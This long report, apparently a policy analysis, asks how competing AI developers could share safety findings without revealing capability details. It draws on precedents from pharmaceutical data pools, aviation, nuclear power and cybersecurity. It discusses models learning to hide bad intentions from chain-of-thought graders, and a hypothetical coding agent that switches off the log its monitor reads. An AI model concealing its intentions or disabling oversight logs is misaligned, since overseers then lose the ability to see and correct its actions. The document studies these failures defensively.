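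Safety researchers disagree about how openly to publish safety work that could also advance capabilities. Some who support interpretability research think it should stay private once it yields insights that could significantly advance capabilities. They would like people at different organisations to promise not to use the results for that purpose and then share freely with each other. One of their arguments is that if alignment takes more steps that must be done in sequence, anything that speeds up capability research leaves less time to complete them.

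Secrecy also slows safety research. People outside the group may spend months repeating work that insiders have already done. The promise would be hard to enforce too, because a researcher who understands why a model fails can't easily forget it when designing the next one.

Much of this dispute depends on how often understanding a model helps someone build a better one. Ren and colleagues left out research on transparency because it lacked established benchmarks, so their correlations don't show how often this happens.

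How much safety findings overlap with capability details probably varies by result. Suppose a developer finds an internal signal that appears when its model is lying. A rival could look for a similar signal in its own model without knowing anything about the developer's architecture, so a short description would be useful and would give away little. A full explanation of how a model plans a long piece of work might help a rival detect bad plans, but it might also help the rival train a model that plans better, and it is hard to see what the developer could leave out to prevent this.

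### What automated graders see

Reasoning models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to catch than one that leaves the intention out.

During reinforcement learning, other language models often grade transcripts, and their scores help set the reward. If the graders can see the chain of thought and penalize bad intentions in it, the model being trained may learn to stop writing those intentions down while still acting on them. This is a reason to hide the chain of thought from the graders.

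OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A statement that automated graders do not see the chain of thought would fit in such a document. The statement is short enough to need almost no redaction, and a rival can immediately use it to check its own graders. The rival also learns that the developer uses automated graders, which is unsurprising, and that the developer gets good results without grading the reasoning, which might be slightly useful.

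The evidence behind a safety statement is harder to share than the statement itself. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* concerns OpenAI's disclosure that graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought in some of the training of recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. A reader trying to judge the damage independently would want to know which training runs the mistake affected, how much the graders' scores counted and what the graders rewarded, all of which are details of how OpenAI trains its models.

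Tests for whether a monitor can read a model's reasoning are easier to share. OpenAI has released datasets and code so that other developers can run such tests and report their results. Its own results are harder to separate from capability details. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly and is easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power to answer. A rival could use this finding to make its models safer, or just to decide how large to make them.

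### Research that rival countries could share

Bucknall and colleagues asked a similar question about countries such as the United States and China. They considered four risks of working together on AI safety: it might advance capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm. They judged four areas of research against these risks using argument and examples, not measurement.

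Two of the areas seemed less risky. The first was verification, which means finding ways to confirm claims about a system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Partners can limit verification to claims that both already know about. However, an inspector in a data centre might also see its security arrangements, and a partner that helped design the method could build in a way to cheat. The second area was writing protocols and codes of good practice, which mostly record what everyone already knows.

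Shared infrastructure and evaluations seemed harder. Software and computing power for safety research can also serve capability research, and evaluations raise the problem of elicitation. But Bucknall and colleagues think partners could test for false or biased content without revealing national secrets, though they could not do the same when testing for cyberattack capabilities. They also see less risk in evaluating the systems that monitor and control a model than in evaluating the model directly.

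A Cold War precedent comes close to purpose-limited sharing. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

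Bucknall and colleagues assessed only the risks of cooperation in each area, and an area can be low in risk because partners tell each other little that is new. A protocol based on common knowledge may bring careless developers up to standard, but it won't reveal a fault that only one developer has seen. Permissive action links are a better model for AI developers because the United States shared something useful that had little to do with how powerful its weapons were.

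### From separable to inseparable

On this evidence, developers can tell safety findings from capability details fairly well for warnings, tests and simple practices, but poorly for methods of training and supervision. The findings rank roughly as follows, from easiest to hardest to separate.

1. A statement that graders do not see the chain of thought. The rival can copy the practice at once, and the sentence contains little else.

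2. A jailbreak report in general terms. It describes an attack and not the developer's training, but the rival has to write its own examples.

3. A test for bad behaviour, such as the hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The rival can build and run it, though the choice of test hints at what went wrong.

4. A dangerous-capability result reported as a threshold. Coarse wording hides the method but cannot hide how far the developer has got.

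5. A narrow fix for a fault that existing tests can measure. Some fixes seem to leave capability unchanged or slightly lower, but they may still show a rival how to train more cheaply.

6. An interpretability result. A way to detect lying may separate easily and an explanation of planning hardly at all, so the middle of the list is only an average.

7. A full dangerous-capability test. A rival needs the elicitation techniques to repeat it properly, and can use them to improve its product.

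8. A fix for reward hacking in training. A warning about one specific leak can travel alone, but the complete fix includes the environments in which the model learns its skills.

9. A method of scalable oversight. The feedback that keeps a model honest on difficult work can also make it better at that work, as happened with human feedback on easier work.

10. A system for automating alignment research. A rival could point it at capability research by changing little more than the score it maximises.

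## Ways to release a finding without its sensitive details

The third premise is that a competitor can still act on a safety finding after the sender removes the capability details. Whether this is true depends mostly on how much detail the report keeps, and partly on whether a third party or a cryptographic method can supply what the sender withholds.

### Six levels of detail

A report on a failure can state that the failure exists, how severe it is and when it appears. It can also include the cause, the fix and an example that others can reproduce.

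In a hypothetical incident, a developer's coding agent works alone on long tasks while a second model, the monitor, reads a log of everything the agent does. The developer discovers that the agent sometimes switches off the log.

| Level | The invented report | What the recipient gains | What the sender exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | "Our agent has switched off the log that our monitor reads." | A reason to look | A fault that the public may hold against it |
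| 2. Severity | "It happened in 7 of every 10,000 long runs and did no damage." | A sense of how urgent the problem is | Little, if it gives a rate and not the number of runs |
| 3. Conditions | "It happens when the disk is nearly full, usually after six hours of work." | A place to search in its own records | How long its agents work unattended |
| 4. Reproducible example | A small test machine with a nearly full disk, a task, and a script that detects whether the log stops | A result for its own model | Its internal tools, unless it rebuilds the example from public software |
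| 5. Cause | "Most of our training tasks ran on small disks. Stopping the log freed space, and we did not penalise it." | A specific mistake to look for in its own training | How it builds tasks and sets rewards |
| 6. Fix | "We added 3,000 tasks with protected logs late in training. The behaviour stopped, and the agent also finished more tasks." | A method to copy | Part of the recipe for a better agent |

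A rival that receives only the first level will probably do nothing, because it already knows many ways an agent could misbehave. The Frontier Model Forum warns that vague sharing arrangements can overwhelm participants with information that lacks context or clear relevance to their decisions. The rate helps the rival decide whether to investigate, but the rival can compare it with its own rate only if both companies count runs the same way.

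Once the rival knows the conditions, it can search its records for full disks and logs that stop. The sender can describe the conditions a little less precisely and they will still be almost as useful to the rival. Writing "after several hours" instead of "after six hours", for example, reveals less about how the sender uses its agents.

The reproducible example probably adds the most. Without it, the rival has to take the sender's word or look for the failure itself. At a rate of 7 in 10,000, the rival would need about 4,300 long runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once. The example recreates the conditions that provoke the failure, so far fewer runs may be enough. The rival still can't confirm what happened at the sender's company, but it mainly needs to know how its own model behaves.

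A result that shows no problem is harder to interpret. The rival's agent may use different tools, or it may behave well only because it detects that the test is artificial. If the rival trains its model on the example, the example will be much less useful as a test.

A higher level does not always expose more. An example the sender rebuilds from public software may reveal less than an exact description of the conditions. The sender could also suggest a different fix, keeping the log on a second machine that the agent can't reach, which reveals nothing about training and works whatever the cause. The sender could therefore share the first four levels and this simpler fix, and withhold the cause and the training method. The rival could protect its log the same day, but it would not learn that its training may be teaching its agent to stop any program that gets in the way.

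### Handling labels

Computer security teams often label sensitive messages under the Traffic Light Protocol, a scheme that FIRST, an association of such teams, maintains. The sender chooses a label according to how far the message may travel:

- RED is for named recipients only, such as the people present at a meeting.
- AMBER allows limited distribution, and AMBER+STRICT keeps the message inside the recipient's organisation.
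- GREEN allows recipients to pass the message around their community but not to publish it.
- CLEAR allows anyone to share it.

doc.surf's *Traffic light protocol* explains that FIRST introduced AMBER+STRICT in version 2.0, which also renamed the old WHITE label CLEAR. The rules for using the labels are simple. According to FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the sender of an email puts the label in the subject line and again in the body, before the information itself. The sender also has to make sure that recipients understand the rules. A recipient who wants to share the message more widely must get the sender's explicit permission.

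In the hypothetical case, the developer might label the warning about full disks GREEN so that smaller companies hear of it, and label the working example AMBER+STRICT.

The label does not change the content of a message. If the developer sends its training fix to a rival under RED, the label may keep the fix from a third company, but the rival the developer most worries about already has it. The labels restrict who may read a message but not what readers may do with it, though the Frontier Model Forum's agreement adds a list of permitted safety uses. The sender has to trust every reader, and the labels do not help the recipient check whether the report is true.

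### An honest broker for toxicology data

Drug companies test candidate drugs on animals before giving them to people, and most of the results used to stay in company archives, often on paper. In January 2010, 13 drug companies, including Novartis, Bayer and Pfizer, began pooling these results with academic groups and smaller firms in a European project called eTOX, to predict the toxicity of new compounds from that of old ones. The most sensitive detail was a compound's chemical structure, because even if the compound had failed, competitors might be interested in related ones.

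The companies appointed Lhasa Limited, a British non-profit with a long record of handling confidential chemical data, as an intermediary they called the "honest broker". *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction* (Cases, Briggs and colleagues, 2014) describes how the arrangement worked.

1. Each company sorted its own studies by sensitivity. It could make a study public, share it in full with the other members, share the toxic effects without the compound's structure or intended action, or keep the study to itself.

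2. The company or a contractor copied the results from the old reports into a standard format.

3. The company uploaded its confidential and non-confidential files separately. Lhasa checked them for errors and stored the confidential information in a database of its own.

4. Members searched the shared results. They could find a confidential compound by its toxic effects but not by its structure.

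5. Researchers who were building predictive models could use the hidden structures if they signed a secrecy agreement.

By the end of 2016, the database held 8,196 studies of 1,947 compounds, according to *Legacy data sharing to improve drug safety assessment* (Sanz, Pognan and colleagues). The owners had disclosed the structures of 75 percent of the compounds. The figure in April 2014 was 61 percent, judging by the counts in *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* (Briggs, Barber and colleagues, 2014). The companies may have grown more willing to share, or they may have added less sensitive compounds later. Sanz and colleagues think that trust gained by working together, along with contracts and technical protections, helped overcome the companies' initial apprehension.

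The members used the database and public sources to develop nearly 200 predictive models. Only 12 predicted organ damage in living animals, which is mostly what the pooled studies recorded. Sanz and colleagues report that companies now use the system daily in early safety assessment, but they do not estimate how many toxic drugs it has identified. The companies evidently thought the exchange worth continuing, since a successor project, eTRANSAFE, shared more than 10,000 studies.

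It was also slow. The project cost €18.7 million over seven years, and after three years the database contained only 160 substances. The eTOX Consortium's *IMI1 Final Project Report* (2017) acknowledges that letting each company classify its own data delayed the researchers who needed it, and recommends agreeing at the start on how much of its data each company should share openly with the others.

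The broker could hide a compound's structure, but the database still revealed something about what its members were working on. One company found that others had already used more than 15 percent of the stored compounds to pursue the drug target it was interested in. A search can also reveal the searcher's plans, so the companies arranged to install the system behind their own firewalls.

The members had to trust Lhasa with the hidden structures. They also had to trust each other's selection of studies, because Lhasa could catch a badly entered study but not one that a company had never submitted.

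AI developers could use an intermediary in much the same way. It would receive all six levels of the invented report and pass on the first four. However, removing the sender's name, as aviation does with safety data, would hide less than it did in eTOX, which had 13 companies and almost 2,000 compounds. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and their models differ in recognisable ways. AI developers would also have more to lose by sharing than drug companies did, because they compete on whether their agents can be relied on. In Biotech Spain's *Culmination of the eTRANSAFE project to share data*, Ferran Sanz, academic coordinator of that successor project, explains that sharing was more feasible because safety is not the main area in which drug companies compete.

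### Joint computation without pooling

Competitors can also calculate a joint result without giving their data to anyone. Suppose three developers want to know how many times in total their agents have switched off a log, and the true counts are 14, 3 and 40. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one developer adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own.

| Developer | True count | Random numbers | Number it announces |
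|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | +500 (with B), +200 (with C) | 714 |
| B | 3 | −500 (with A), +900 (with C) | 403 |
| C | 40 | −200 (with A), −900 (with B) | −1,060 |

The announced numbers add up to 57, the correct total, because every random number cancels out. No single developer can work out another's count, but two of them could work out the third's by combining what they know. Any of them could also enter a false count without the others noticing.

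Ten drug companies applied the same general idea to training a model in a project called MELLODDY, which used federated learning. Each company trained a copy of the model on its own data and shared only the changes to the model. After each round of training, a shared platform combined the companies' changes cryptographically. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2023) describes the platform as the first to do this at industrial scale without sharing the companies' confidential data.

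The data covered more than 21 million molecules and 2.6 billion measurements, and all ten companies improved their own models. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review of the field, notes that the gains were modest. Joint training closed 4 percent of the gap to a perfect score for models that sort compounds into classes and 2 percent for models that predict a quantity. A classifier that scored 0.70 without joint training would therefore reach about 0.71 with it.

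The companies gained more in the range of compounds they could make predictions about. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports a median increase of 12 percent in conformal efficiency, which roughly measures how often a model can make a prediction with high confidence. *MELLODDY* (2022), the project's own account of its results, reports markedly larger improvements on tasks involving a drug's safety and how the body processes it. That is encouraging for sharing safety data, though the paper also reports diminishing returns as the companies added more data.

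These gains required a lot of computing. Kubermatic, a contractor on the project, reports that three months of work in the second year took over 900,000 hours of rented server time. The goal for the final year was a one percent improvement for each company.

Federated learning hides the raw data, but the trained model may retain traces of it. Even a list of which companies' compounds resemble each other would be sensitive. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that the MELLODDY partners therefore could not calculate all the similarities between their compounds. This made it harder to divide the data fairly for training and testing. The partners had to trust the platform's software and the people who audited it. Each could check the benefit by testing the joint model on its own data, but could not inspect what the others had contributed.

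Frontier developers could use the method to train a shared jailbreak detector on conversations that none of them is willing to release. It is less suited to a new kind of failure, because every participant must already have relevant data in a compatible form. If, for example, only one developer has noticed that its agent switches off logs, it can warn the others much more easily in a sentence.

*Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes a pilot in which five drug companies are testing federated learning on biologic drugs such as antibodies.

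### Proving a test result without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that its model obtained a certain test result while keeping the weights secret.

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights. The code does not reveal the weights, but the developer can't change them later without also changing the code.

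2. The recipient sends the test questions.

3. The developer runs the model and returns the answers, with a proof that the committed weights produced them.

4. The recipient checks the proof against the commitment and marks the answers.

A cryptographic proof of inference takes much longer to produce than to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports measurements of an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. If each question in a multiple-choice test needed one such proof, producing the proofs for 1,000 questions would take about four and a half days.

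Proving a longer answer takes much more time, because a model normally produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a model with 13 billion parameters, *DiFR* (2025) gives 803 seconds to prove each step and 986 seconds to prepare the commitment. At those rates, a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days to prove and 23 days of preparing commitments. The 23-day figure may be too high, since a developer can reuse its commitment to the weights. Even 18 days per answer rules out testing an agent that writes thousands of tokens on every task.

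Researchers have found ways to reduce some of the time and computation involved. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many machines can work at once. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims that its framework can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with proofs that do not grow with the model. This keeps the recipient's work small, but the developer still has to produce the proofs.

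*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a much faster method, which takes milliseconds. It reveals values along a path through the model instead of proving the whole calculation. Its proofs are about 3.4 megabytes and include some of the model's weights. A developer might accept this disclosure for a single test but would presumably worry about how much a rival could collect over many tests.

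A full proof lets the recipient check the calculation without trusting the developer's word, which none of the other methods allows. The recipient still has to trust that the developer committed to the model it actually uses. In NanoZK, for instance, the checker compares the commitment with the model's announced identity, so somebody has to make sure the announcement is true. A proof also doesn't show that the developer tried to bring out the model's full ability or kept the test questions out of training. The answers also remain visible in this simple version, which would be a problem for a test on building weapons.

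These proofs are most useful when a developer has a reason to lie, such as when it claims that its model has passed a dangerous-capability test. For now, though, a trusted evaluator with access to the model could check such a claim with far fewer resources than a proof would require. Rivals can usually take a company's warning about its own model seriously without proof, because the company gains little by inventing a fault.

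### Failures that depend on training

One objection is that toxicology is a misleading precedent. Another company can understand that a compound damages rats' livers at a certain dose without knowing how chemists made it, but an AI failure may make little sense without the training that produced it. A rival that hears about the disabled log cannot tell whether the cause was the reward, the training tasks or the agent's tools, so it cannot tell whether its own model is likely to do the same.

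But toxicity results also depend on sensitive details, as a case described by Briggs and colleagues shows. Two of a company's drug candidates reduced rats' red blood cells and increased their platelets. Both contained a benzoic acid group, and the company's chemists wondered whether removing it would help. In the eTOX database, 18 percent of compounds with that group had such blood effects, compared with 26 percent of all compounds, so the group was probably not the cause.

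A search for the same combination of effects found 20 compounds. Two stood out because they resembled the candidates in structure and acted on a related drug target. Both had also affected dogs. The evidence suggested that the problem came from the drugs' intended action in the body, not from an unintended effect of their chemistry.

If the owner had classified those two compounds as confidential, the search would have returned their toxic effects without the structures or the target. The compounds would have looked no more relevant than the other 18, and the company would probably have missed the explanation. The eTOX companies made their findings useful partly by disclosing the sensitive detail for most compounds, and AI developers may be unwilling to do the same.

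AI developers have the advantage that a recipient can run the sender's example on its own model hundreds of times, whereas the drug company was consulting old studies partly to avoid more animal experiments. If the recipient's own agent switches off the log, the recipient has a problem to fix regardless of how the sender trained its model.

The third premise therefore seems sound for failures that a recipient can reproduce, but much weaker for others. Some failures appear only partway through training, or only in a model more capable than any the recipient has. The recipient then cannot reproduce the failure, and a description that omits the cause may be of little use.

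An intermediary could help with some of these cases. In eTOX, researchers worked with hidden structures under secrecy agreements and gave the companies predictive models. Similarly, two AI developers could each describe their training to an intermediary, which would tell the recipient only whether it had made the same mistake as the sender. A "yes" would still let the recipient infer part of the sender's training from its own. The intermediary would also need enough expertise to recognise the cause, which the sender may not know.

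Cryptography helps less here. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a method for proving facts about how a developer trained a model without revealing the confidential parts. It estimates the computation needed for models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding up measurements of separate operations on artificial data. Even a practical version would only confirm that the training happened as the developer described. It would not show which part of the training made the agent switch off its log, so a rival that moved its own log to a safer machine still would not know what else its agent had learned to switch off.

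## Safety data shared by competitors in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity

The fourth premise is that developers will keep to the rule and share their redacted findings even while they compete. Other industries have decades of experience with whether commercial rivals share safety information. Airlines and nuclear utilities have built lasting exchanges. American organisations have done much worse at pooling information on cyberattacks, even though that information reveals almost nothing about their products.

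### Airlines

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots to report their mistakes, but few wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which understood aircraft and had no power to punish anyone, began collecting the reports instead. Its analysts may call the person who reported an incident for more details. They then send back the part of the form with the person's name and remove other identifying details before adding the report to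 a public database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reports it within ten days and it involved no crime or accident.

Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report, and many thousands do every year. The database is useful for identifying problems, but it cannot show how often they happen because it contains only incidents that people chose to report.

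Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in the late 1990s. The team studied past accidents, chose the precautions that would have prevented the most deaths, and tracked whether airlines adopted them. One precaution was a system that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The team aimed to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80 percent in ten years, and the FAA claims it fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008.

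It is hard to say how much of this fall came from sharing. The FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations, and it made the ground-warning system compulsory. Fatal accidents were already rare, so a few crashes could change the rate a lot. The team also worked largely from accident investigations, which are public. The airlines' confidential data can explain very little of the fall, because the airlines began pooling it nationally only near the end of the period.

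The FAA and the airline industry launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) in 2007 (FAA, 2020). It pools incident reports from airline staff and data recorded on ordinary flights. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, acts as the intermediary. According to *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)*, participants sign a memorandum that lets them exchange de-identified data and limits the disclosure of proprietary information. In return, they get exclusive access to the programme's analyses. An airline can compare itself with the industry average without seeing any one competitor's record.

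Pooling safety data helps because an airline often cannot interpret its own data. If its crews keep getting ground-proximity warnings near one airport, they may be flying badly or the approach may be badly designed. If every airline's crews get the same warnings, the approach is the more likely cause.

HSToday reports that by September 2020 ASIAS had data from 41 airlines, which the FAA says account for 99 percent of air carrier operations. *Peripheral Vision* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that the benefits of membership also attracted business aviation operators.

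Protecting the airlines limited others' use of the data. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2012), the transport department's watchdog, found that concerns about proprietary data had restricted access for most FAA and industry representatives. The office reported in *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) that access was still limited, even for the FAA's own safety inspectors. Inspectors could probably have used the data to make the airlines they oversaw safer, but those airlines might then have stopped supplying it.

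Airlines also depend on their employees to report mistakes, and a related programme lets staff report safety violations to their employer and the FAA without fear of reprisal. According to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*, inspectors general found inconsistent use and potential abuse of the programme, and stressed that it was not meant to be an amnesty. The programme had also caused trouble between airlines and pilot unions, and American and Delta had dropped out.

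Good data does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in a little over three years. These incidents were on record before the collision, but nobody had moved the helicopter route.

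### Nuclear utilities

The accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 also followed a warning that had not reached the plant's operators. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactors at both plants, urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions. The company had not done so when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

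The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. INPO collects fault reports from every American nuclear plant, works out which ones matter elsewhere, and sends the lessons to the other plants. About every two years it also sends a team, including staff from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant. The team checks whether the plant has acted on the earlier lessons, so a utility cannot simply ignore them.

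INPO keeps its inspection reports and grades from the public, but the industry's chief executives have learned how each other's plants scored at an annual meeting. The utilities' mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. INPO lacks legal power, so it relies on embarrassment and financial pressure.

Federal law also makes the utilities share the cost of accidents. If a reactor accident causes more damage than its owner's insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, and each can now owe more than $150 million per reactor. In the condition for sharing given earlier, this makes L, the sender's own loss from a rival's accident, large and certain. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because the utilities also expected the public to turn against all of them if one had another serious accident.

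The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO's peer pressure relied on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant, so its owner could no longer earn money from it. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's leadership had to change, and the chairman and president soon left.

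American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their maximum output around 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s. Emergency shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor to fewer than one. INPO probably contributed to these improvements by spreading better operating practices, but the regulator also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island. Utilities also had a reason to avoid shutdowns because they earned nothing from idle reactors.

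The main criticism of INPO is that its secrecy shuts out the public. Executives at distant utilities can find out what grade a reactor received, but the people who live beside it cannot. In 1984 a group connected with the campaign organisation Public Citizen asked the regulator for INPO reports it held. The request led to litigation, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could withhold information that companies had supplied voluntarily and would not normally publish.

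INPO defends its secrecy by arguing that plant staff speak more freely when their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. This is plausible, but the secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check how good the inspections are. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the cooling water. The damage had developed over several years, and INPO's inspections during that time had not led anyone to find it.

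### Companies under cyberattack

In cybersecurity, competitors face a shared danger because an attacker may try the same trick on many targets. In 1998 the American government encouraged companies that run essential services to set up an information-sharing centre for each sector, and banks set one up the next year. A bank that receives a fraudulent email can give the centre the sender's address so that other banks can block it. The bank does not have to reveal anything about its customers or business.

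Companies still worried that admitting to an attack could bring lawsuits. After several large breaches, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law covers "cyber threat indicators", such as a malicious internet address or a way of defeating a security control, and "defensive measures" against them. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General (2025) explains in its *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* that private companies are safe from liability if they follow the required sharing procedures, which include removing unrelated personal information.

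The law also stops regulators from using what a company shares to take action against its lawful activities, and it exempts the exchanges from antitrust law. The antitrust agencies had issued a reassuring statement on the subject a year earlier. Justice Department officials reported that, despite these protections, some companies expected sharing to cause legal and competitive problems, including antitrust ones.

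The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started a free programme called Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016. Members send cyber threat indicators in a machine-readable format, analysts remove personal details, and the system distributes the indicators to the other members. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives the programme's size over time (CISA is the department's cybersecurity agency).

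| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The inspector general's 2024 review highlighted a 93 percent fall in indicators between 2020 and 2022. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, this happened mainly because one federal agency stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns about transferring its data. CISA also paused its promotion of the programme in May 2022, without explanation. Commercial rivalry therefore does not explain the collapse. The programme depended on a single large contributor, since half the participants left in 2021 but the number of indicators fell by only 18 percent that year.

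The recovery in 2024 was equally fragile because it depended largely on one cybersecurity platform that joined that March. The platform added more than 4 million indicators to each of two collections, supplying 89 percent of those in the collection open to all members and 83 percent of those in the federal collection, so everyone else together supplied fewer than 2.3 million of the year's total.

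These totals also overstate how much companies received. In 2017, for example, the total was 1.7 million indicators, but private companies received only about 332,000. The rest was the federal feed, which included the same 332,000. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) could not confirm the reported numbers for 2019 and 2020, partly because CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases.

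### Free-riding and useless warnings

Most members of the federal programme received information but did not share any. *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2020) reports that only 2 of 188 participants shared indicators with CISA in 2017, and 9 of 252 did so in 2018.

This is free-riding, or enjoying a common benefit without contributing to it. Suppose a company would have to spend $500 of staff time to prepare a warning that would save each of 250 other members $100. The members would gain $25,000, but the company would gain nothing by sharing and would still receive everyone else's warnings if it stayed silent, so even a very small cost would be enough to stop it from sharing.

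Selfishness explains only part of the low numbers. Some members wanted to contribute but could not. Smaller companies and agencies often lacked the staff to convert their findings into the required format, although they could have sent them by email. Others may have preferred to use the sharing centre for their own sector.

The federal cyber programme sends threat indicators to its members whether or not they contribute any. ASIAS gives its members a better reason to contribute, because only those who join under its terms can use its confidential analyses. INPO does not rely on goodwill either, since its inspectors visit every plant.

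Much of what the cyber programme distributed was also of little use. In 2020 the DHS Office of Inspector General reported that 11 of the 17 participants it consulted thought the indicators lacked the context they needed to decide what to do. Six had to add information from other sources, though five found the programme effective or helpful. An internet address alone does not show why somebody considers it dangerous or whether attackers still use it. Some of the addresses were harmless, and a company that blocked one could cut off legitimate traffic.

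Redaction caused part of this problem. Treasury officials told the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General that when other agencies declassified an indicator, they often sent it without any context. This protected the agencies' sources but left the recipient with little to act on. Some warnings also reached the Treasury's security centre weeks or months after the attackers had been active. Energy Department officials described partners who were tired of receiving so many indicators.

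CISA now scores indicators so that members can filter out doubtful ones. Investigators for the 2025 review approached 135 participants, but only 10 replied. The private participants who spoke to them called the programme useful, though satisfied participants may have been more likely to reply.

### The 2015 law in late 2026

Congress wrote the law to expire on 30 September 2025. It lapsed briefly that autumn and again early in 2026, and each time Congress revived it for a few months, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports. The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026.

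The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but the Senate has not begun debating its own version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has held up a separate long-term renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wants it to include a provision on speech.

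The uncertainty over whether the law will expire matters for AI because the Treasury has set up a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, through which companies and agencies can find and patch vulnerabilities quickly. Industry groups warned Congress in July that Gold Eagle depends on the law's protections. A company's lawyers may hesitate to approve a permanent sharing arrangement under a law that keeps coming within weeks of expiring.

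### Four conditions

| | Do firms compete on safety? | Is there a regulator behind the scheme? | Does the sender have legal protection? | Does the information reveal product secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Very little | Yes, a strong one | Yes for many honest mistakes, and airlines' data is de-identified | Rarely |
| Nuclear power | Very little | Yes, a strong one | Partly, through confidentiality | Rarely |
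| Cybersecurity | Some firms do | Only weakly, since sharing is voluntary | Yes, while the 2015 law lasts | Almost never |
| AI developers | Partly | Only weakly | Partly, for cyber threats | Often |

The cybersecurity programme offers the strongest legal protection and handles the least sensitive information, yet it has had the most trouble getting members to contribute. Removing the reasons not to share was evidently not enough. The airlines and nuclear utilities also had incentives to share, which came from regulators, insurers and the fear that one company's accident would frighten the whole industry's customers.

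Three cases cannot show which condition matters most. INPO began when most utilities had local monopolies, so a utility lost no customers by helping to improve a plant in another state. Many nuclear plants later had to compete in electricity markets, and INPO survived the change. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that safety did not get worse at plants sold to competing companies. This is mildly encouraging for AI developers, though INPO was already well established when the plants began to compete.

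### What AI developers have and lack

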